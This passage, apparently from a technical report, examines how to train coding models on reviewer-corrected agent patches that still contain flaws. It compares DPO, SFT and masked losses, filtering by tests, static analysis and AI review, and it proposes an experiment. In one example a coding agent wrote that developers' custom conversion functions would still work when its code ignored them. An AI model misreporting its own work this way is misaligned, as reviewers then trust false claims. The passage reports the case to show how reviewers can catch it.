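The edits also differ in size. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions changed an average of 1,108 characters, not much less than the 1,258 that separated two answers Llama wrote independently, while the reviewer of the page function changed six characters. None of these studies shows how well DPO works when the preferred and rejected texts are almost identical, though the earlier analysis suggests that such pairs could be prone to likelihood displacement.

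Geng and colleagues suggest that future work could make preference pairs by collecting light human edits of weak models' answers, which would be close to using corrected patches.

### Partly correct programs as preferred examples

A few coding studies have tried using programs that fail some of their tests as preferred examples. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained a reward model to tell good programs from bad ones. One version treated only programs that passed every test as good, while another accepted any program that passed more than 70% of its tests. The strict version worked better both for training a coding model and for choosing the best of several programs.

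The researchers think that the partly correct programs made the labels less reliable. The looser rule may also have removed useful comparisons. A program that passes 80% of its tests and one that passes all of them both count as good under that rule, so the reward model gets no pair that shows why the second is better. A company that labels every merged patch "good" would lose the same information.

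*Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) describes a similar choice in DPO training. A model wrote both programs and tests, but only 45% of the problems had a program that passed all the tests. To use the remaining problems, the researchers tried accepting a preferred program that passed most of its tests and scored higher than the rejected one. They kept the requirement that preferred programs pass every test, concluding that data quality mattered more than quantity. Because the model wrote the tests, mistakes in them may have caused some of the failures.

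Partial credit has also had limited benefits in reinforcement learning. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward for the share of tests passed with a reward only for passing them all. Partial credit sped up early learning, but the two models ended up solving nearly the same problems, differing on only 97 of about 3,500 training tasks. The experiment didn't use preferred examples, but it suggests that rewarding partial progress doesn't by itself lead a model to full solutions.

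These three studies measure correctness with tests, so they can't show what happens to flaws that the tests miss. They also compare separate attempts at a problem rather than an agent's patch with a corrected version of it. No published experiment appears to have trained a coding model on partially corrected patches and then counted the remaining flaws in its new code.

The debugging data that Wu and colleagues collected could support such an experiment. Some of their programs went through several failed repairs before one passed. A researcher could train a model to prefer a later failing version to an earlier one. Tests that both versions fail would help identify the bugs they share, and the researcher could measure how often the model makes those mistakes before and after training.

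## Deciding how each corrected patch should be used

Until someone runs that experiment, a company that stores corrected patches has to rely on indirect evidence to decide how to train on them. It can decide separately for each patch, based on whether the reviewer's edit improved it, whether any known flaw remains, and whether the merged version is better than what the current model would write.

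### Four ways to use a patch

| Use | Does the edit improve the patch? | Is it free of known flaws? | Does the merged version beat the current model? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and compare | Yes | Yes | Yes | DPO plus SFT |
| Compare only | Yes | Not required | Not required | DPO |
| Copy only the changed lines | Some of the changed lines do | Not required | The model still makes the mistake that those lines fix | Masked SFT |
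| Discard | No, or nobody can tell | – | – | None |

The company tries the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first that fits. The loss for each patch is then

$$L = a\,L_{\text{DPO}} + b\,L_{\text{SFT}} + c\,L_{\text{masked}}$$

where the weights $(a, b, c)$ are $(1, \lambda, 0)$ for copy and compare, $(1, 0, 0)$ for compare only, $(0, 0, 1)$ for the changed lines and $(0, 0, 0)$ for discard. In their combined method, Misra and colleagues add the SFT term to every pair. Here a patch with a known flaw doesn't get that term, because it would reinforce the flaw.

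The page function belongs in the "compare only" row because its edit is a clear improvement but leaves three known flaws. The preference loss should weight the two versions equally, as ordinary DPO does, so that the query flaw cancels out.

A comparison can be useful even if the current model already writes better code than the merged version, although Geng and colleagues got mixed results on code. If most of a company's merged versions are worse than its model's own patches, APO-down may work better than DPO.

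When an edit mixes a good change with a bad one, it is worth training the model to copy only the good changed lines. Suppose the reviewer had corrected the page number but also wrapped the database call in a `try` block that hides every error. DPO would reward both changes, but a mask can select only the `start` line.

A language model can help separate the changes by working out what each one was for. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first and merged versions of 100 pull requests by people and asked it to write the review comments that might have led to the changes. On average, it recovered 81% of the 126 comments reviewers had actually made. This method explains only the lines that changed, so finding the remaining flaws requires other checks.

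To see whether the merged version is better than what the current model writes, the company can have the model attempt the same task several times and run the same tests on every attempt. If most attempts at the page function had only the extra-row flaw, training the model to copy the merged version would make it worse.

### Tests and static analysis

The project's own tests are a weak check, because the merged version has usually passed them already. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the correct patch for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests. For 77% of the issues, at least one changed version still passed every test. In one case, the correct patch changed a function's output format and updated a second function that reads this output. An agent's patch updated only the first function and still passed.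 When Li and colleagues added tests for such gaps, the success rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

Each of their added tests had to pass on the known correct patch. A company with only a merged version has no such reference and shouldn't use the merged version as one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 real pull requests and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4–4.8% exposed the fault. The usual test-writing tools make this worse by rewriting or discarding any test that fails on the current code. For the page function, such a tool might produce a test asserting that page 1 holds eleven rows.

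The tests should therefore come from the task description, and the company should run them on both versions.

| Agent patch | Merged version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The edit fixed this behaviour |
| Fails | Fails | A flaw remains, or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The edit broke something, or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Passes | Neither version has a flaw that this test can detect |

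A test that checks whether page 1 holds exactly ten rows fails on both versions of the page function. Someone should compare such a test with the task before recording a flaw, since an incorrect test can also fail on both.

Static analysis of both versions works the same way, and a warning that appears for both probably points to a remaining flaw. An ordinary test might miss the query flaw, but a rule against pasting text into SQL queries would find it in both versions. A company can still train the model to copy a patch that has style warnings, unless it wants to train that style out of the model.

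### A second review

A second reviewer can look for flaws that no test or rule covers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public projects, each with a known bug. Counting only its top five comments, the best reviewer, which ran Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more relevant to a second reviewer, because those bugs had already escaped one review. These reviews cost $3.38 and took 11 minutes on average.

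Other benchmarks give very different detection rates. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects, although two of the three review tools it tested couldn't run code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight recent models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of real vulnerabilities. When Luo and colleagues had AI reviewers examine agents' code without the agents' session logs, the reviewers raised only 23% of the expected points. However, a model had derived those points by comparing the code with a reference solution, and not all of them were confirmed bugs. These rates vary too much for a company to rely on them, so it should measure its own reviewer's detection rate with planted flaws.

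AI reviewers also comment too much for a company to treat every comment as a flaw. The Claude Opus 5 reviewer averaged 6.8 comments per change on changes whose bugs had escaped the first review. If any comment ruled out a patch as a preferred example, almost no patches would be left. A failing test or a person should confirm each finding before it counts as a flaw. A person who follows up on a mistaken comment might still find a real flaw, because in 68% of the cases where an AI reviewer missed a vulnerability, it had commented on the right file but described a different problem.

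The agent's session log can show a reviewer where to look. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent adding a feature to a data-conversion library wrote that developers' custom conversion functions would still work. An AI reviewer read this claim, tested it and found that the new code ignored the functions. Reviewers found 29% of the expected points when given the agent's messages, compared with 23% without them.

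Human reviewers need the right expertise. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), developers compared pairs of programs in which only one had a vulnerability. They judged 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, but when they compared programs for correctness, they chose the right one about 85% of the time. A generalist could probably confirm the extra row but might not be able to rule out an injection vulnerability.

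### Open review threads

If a patch has an open review thread, the discussion is worth reading before copying the patch. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of AI review comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment and usually fixed the problem. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Only 25 were clear cases of a developer agreeing with a suggestion but postponing it, and another 36 needed more discussion.

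A company that discarded every patch with an open review thread would lose many good ones. But if a repair was postponed, the patch has a known flaw and is suitable only for comparison.

Of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected, only 1,056 had a reply. The rest had no discussion to read, so someone has to check whether later changes dealt with the problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this, recording whether each defect raised in an early round of review was later resolved.

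### Waiting for a later fix

Some flaws appear only when people use the code. About half of the follow-up fixes made within a month come in the first week, so even a short wait before deciding how to use a patch helps.

A company has to link each fix to the patch it repairs. Another bug fix opened soon afterwards by the same developer isn't enough to establish that link. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers opened another bug fix within a week of 45.5% of merges. They did this somewhat more often after merging AI-written code, but they also opened more pull requests for new features, so they may have been busier. Looking for fixes to the same files narrows the search, but someone still has to read both changes.

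Many flaws go unfixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which found that 22.7% of the problems that analysis tools detected in agents' changes were still in the latest version of the code. A month without a fix is therefore weak evidence that a patch is sound, especially for code that few people use.

### Ranking three versions

When a follow-up fix arrives, the record has a third version, $y_2$, and the company can rank all three:

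$$y_0 \prec y_1 \prec y_2$$

It should stop using $y_1$ as an example to copy, but $y_1$ is still useful in comparisons. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(y_1 \succ y_0) + L_{\text{DPO}}(y_2 \succ y_1)$$

Suppose a later fix, $y_2$, gives the page function a safe query. Training the model to prefer $y_1$ to $y_0$ has no direct effect on the query, but training it to prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ makes the placeholder more likely and the pasted name less likely, because the merged version, $y_1$, is now the rejected example. The corrected `start` line appears in both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the newer pair barely affects it, and the model still learns that correction from the older pair.

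$y_2$ should contain only the merged version and the fix, since other developers may have changed the same file in the meantime. It also needs its own checks before it is used for training. For example, the safe-query version of the page function still has the extra row and doesn't check for page numbers below 1.

Sometimes the later fix undoes the reviewer's edit, as it might in the example where two errors cancelled each other out. $y_1$ may then be worse than $y_0$, so the company should drop the comparison between $y_0$ and $y_1$ and keep only the pairs where tests show that $y_2$ is better.

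### What the checks achieve for 1,000 patches

Suppose a company has 1,000 corrected patches, 300 of which still have a flaw. It finds 180 of these through tests, analysis tools, a second review and reading open threads, then 30 more by waiting a month. These numbers are invented and assume that the checks never reject a sound patch.

| Stage | Patches left to copy | Of these, still flawed | Share flawed |
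|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |
| After the checks | 820 | 120 | 14.6% |
| After a month | 790 | 90 | 11.4% |

The checks and the wait find 70% of the flawed patches, but about one in nine of the remaining patches is still flawed. If the company took passing everything as absolute evidence that a patch is correct, it would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied only on someone having corrected and merged the patch. To get the flawed share below 5%, the company would have to find at least 264 of the 300 flawed patches.

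Whether a flaw rate of 11.4% is low enough for imitation depends on how often the model's own patches have such flaws. Learning to imitate the 790 patches should make a model more reliable if its own rate is 25%, but less reliable if it is only 5%.

The average also combines types of flaw that filtering affects differently. Suppose 60 of the 300 flawed patches have a flaw that none of the checks can detect and nobody reports. All 60 stay in the set while it shrinks, so their share rises from 6.0% to 7.6%. A model trained to imitate the set could then produce that flaw slightly more often than if the company hadn't filtered at all.

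False alarms have a similar effect. If the checks also reject 70 of the 700 sound patches, 720 patches remain after the wait, and 12.5% of them are flawed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting four things together: the wrong patches caught, the correct ones kept, the unresolved cases and the resources used for checking. No single rate is enough to judge whether more checking is worthwhile.

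The company loses little data if it still uses the rejected patches for comparison. The model has 210 fewer examples to copy, but the company can keep all 1,000 pairs as long as each edit improved the patch. At the price of the best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested, reviewing all 1,000 patches would cost about $3,400, plus the cost of confirming its findings.

The delay may be the more serious drawback, since a month-old patch may come from a model that the company has already replaced. If half of the 30 late discoveries came in the first week, waiting only that week would leave 105 flawed patches among 805, or 13.0%. The company could also use the pairs for DPO immediately and add the SFT term a month later for the patches that still look sound.

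In practice, nobody knows that the true number is 90. The company could estimate it by having experts closely read 100 of the 790 patches, chosen at random. If they found 11 flawed patches, the true share would probably be between 6% and 19%, or higher if the experts also missed some.

### How existing pipelines choose their examples

Published pipelines check much less than this. The most direct example is Clean-PR, from *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It started with 16.4 million GitHub pull requests and removed those that no one had merged or approved, that seemed to come from bots, that had a very short title or description, or that changed no source code in any of 12 languages. This left 3.05 million. Limits on length, files per change and changes per project reduced the total to 2.0 million.

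Zhu and colleagues call the result "verified" because they checked its format. They convert each change into find-and-replace instructions, then confirm that these reproduce the merged code exactly. They describe no test runs, static analysis or search for later fixes. If a developer added the page function to an existing file and gave the change a reasonable title and description, the function would pass every filter with its three flaws intact.

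Review comments come after the code in the training text, so even if a reviewer wrote "this should use a placeholder", the model would still learn to write the unsafe query first. The collection could also include a later pull request that repairs the query, as a separate example to copy. The model would then learn to write the flaw when adding the function and to fix it when asked.

A 32-billion-parameter model solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on Clean-PR and then on a smaller set of worked examples, compared with 17.6% after training on the smaller set alone. This is good evidence that merged code, despite its flaws, can teach a model to resolve issues. But the benchmark's tests don't measure whether the model also became more likely to write code vulnerable to SQL injection.

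Liu and colleagues' CodeFavor method trains a model to judge which of two programs is better. One of its two data sources is a set of 22,469 commits. A language model decides whether each commit "clearly improves" the code, and 91.9% pass. This tests relative quality, and the page function's edit would surely pass.

That filter suits CodeFavor's purpose because the judge learns from a comparison and both versions share the remaining flaws. Each pair also states the criterion on which the newer version is better, such as readability or efficiency, which limits what the judge learns from it. The filter would be too weak for choosing programs to copy. The same model also rewrites both versions to emphasise the difference, which could remove a flaw or introduce a new one.

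CodeFavor's other source starts with programs written by a small model, which a larger model criticises and revises. The larger model is instructed to focus on one significant weakness and not to worry about "trivial pitfalls", including missing input validation. A revised page function could therefore still accept page 0 even if the larger model had noticed the problem. The instruction is reasonable for making clear comparisons, but a model trained to copy the revised programs would also be trained to copy their omissions.

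### A test of whether training teaches the flaws

An experiment could settle much of this by training the same model on the same pairs with each loss and counting each type of flaw separately. It could well start with the method Charoosaei and colleagues used to plant faults. They made small changes to correct code, kept the ones that the project's tests missed, and confirmed that some other test could detect each one. Li and colleagues list suitable changes, including moving the end of a slice and altering a comparison. The experimenters could add SQL injections and missing checks by hand.

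Each agent patch would have two planted flaws, and the merged version would fix one and keep the other. The remaining flaw should sometimes come before the edit, sometimes after it, and sometimes be a missing check. Every pair should also have a clean copy, with the same task and edit but without the remaining flaw in either version.

The researchers would then train eight copies of one model, using each of four methods (SFT, masked SFT, DPO, and DPO plus SFT) once on the flawed pairs and once on the clean pairs. They should repeat each run with different random seeds. The trained models and the original model would then write code for new tasks from other projects where each flaw is possible. A hidden test for each flaw would measure how often it appears. With about 700 tasks per flaw, most experiments of this kind would detect a rise in the flaw's frequency from 10% to 15%.

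If the remaining flaws are more common in the training pairs than in the untrained model's code, the earlier analysis of the losses predicts these changes in each flaw's rate:

| Training on the flawed pairs | Flaw before the edit | Flaw after the edit | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Masked SFT | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| DPO | Little change | Little change, or a rise if the model separates the two contexts | Little change |
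| DPO plus SFT | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The strongest evidence that SFT teaches the flaws would be that they appear more often than in the untrained model's output after training on the flawed pairs, without a similar increase after training on the clean pairs. If the flaws increased equally in both cases, something else about the training would be responsible. If they didn't increase after SFT on the flawed pairs, that would be evidence against the main worry about imitation, at least for that model and amount of data.

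If a model trained with DPO produces the flaw equally often after the flawed and clean pairs, that would support the idea that shared flaws cancel. If it produces a flaw that comes before the edit more often after the flawed pairs, that would show that cancellation in the loss doesn't protect the model in practice, perhaps because the model uses the same weights for similar programs. If masked SFT also raised the rate, the likely cause would be that the flawed lines were still in the model's context during training.

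These results would mean little unless the flaw that the reviewer fixed also became less common. If it didn't, the model may have learned too little from the pairs for its other flaws to change. The researchers should also count how often the model writes queries, because a model that stopped writing them would have no injection flaws.

The untrained model may rarely write the planted flaws, whereas the flaws that remain in real patches were written by an agent. A second version of the experiment should therefore start from the model's own patches, use hidden tests and expert reading to find flaws, and correct only one flaw in each patch. This would take more work, but the pairs would use real partially corrected patches whose remaining flaws are known.
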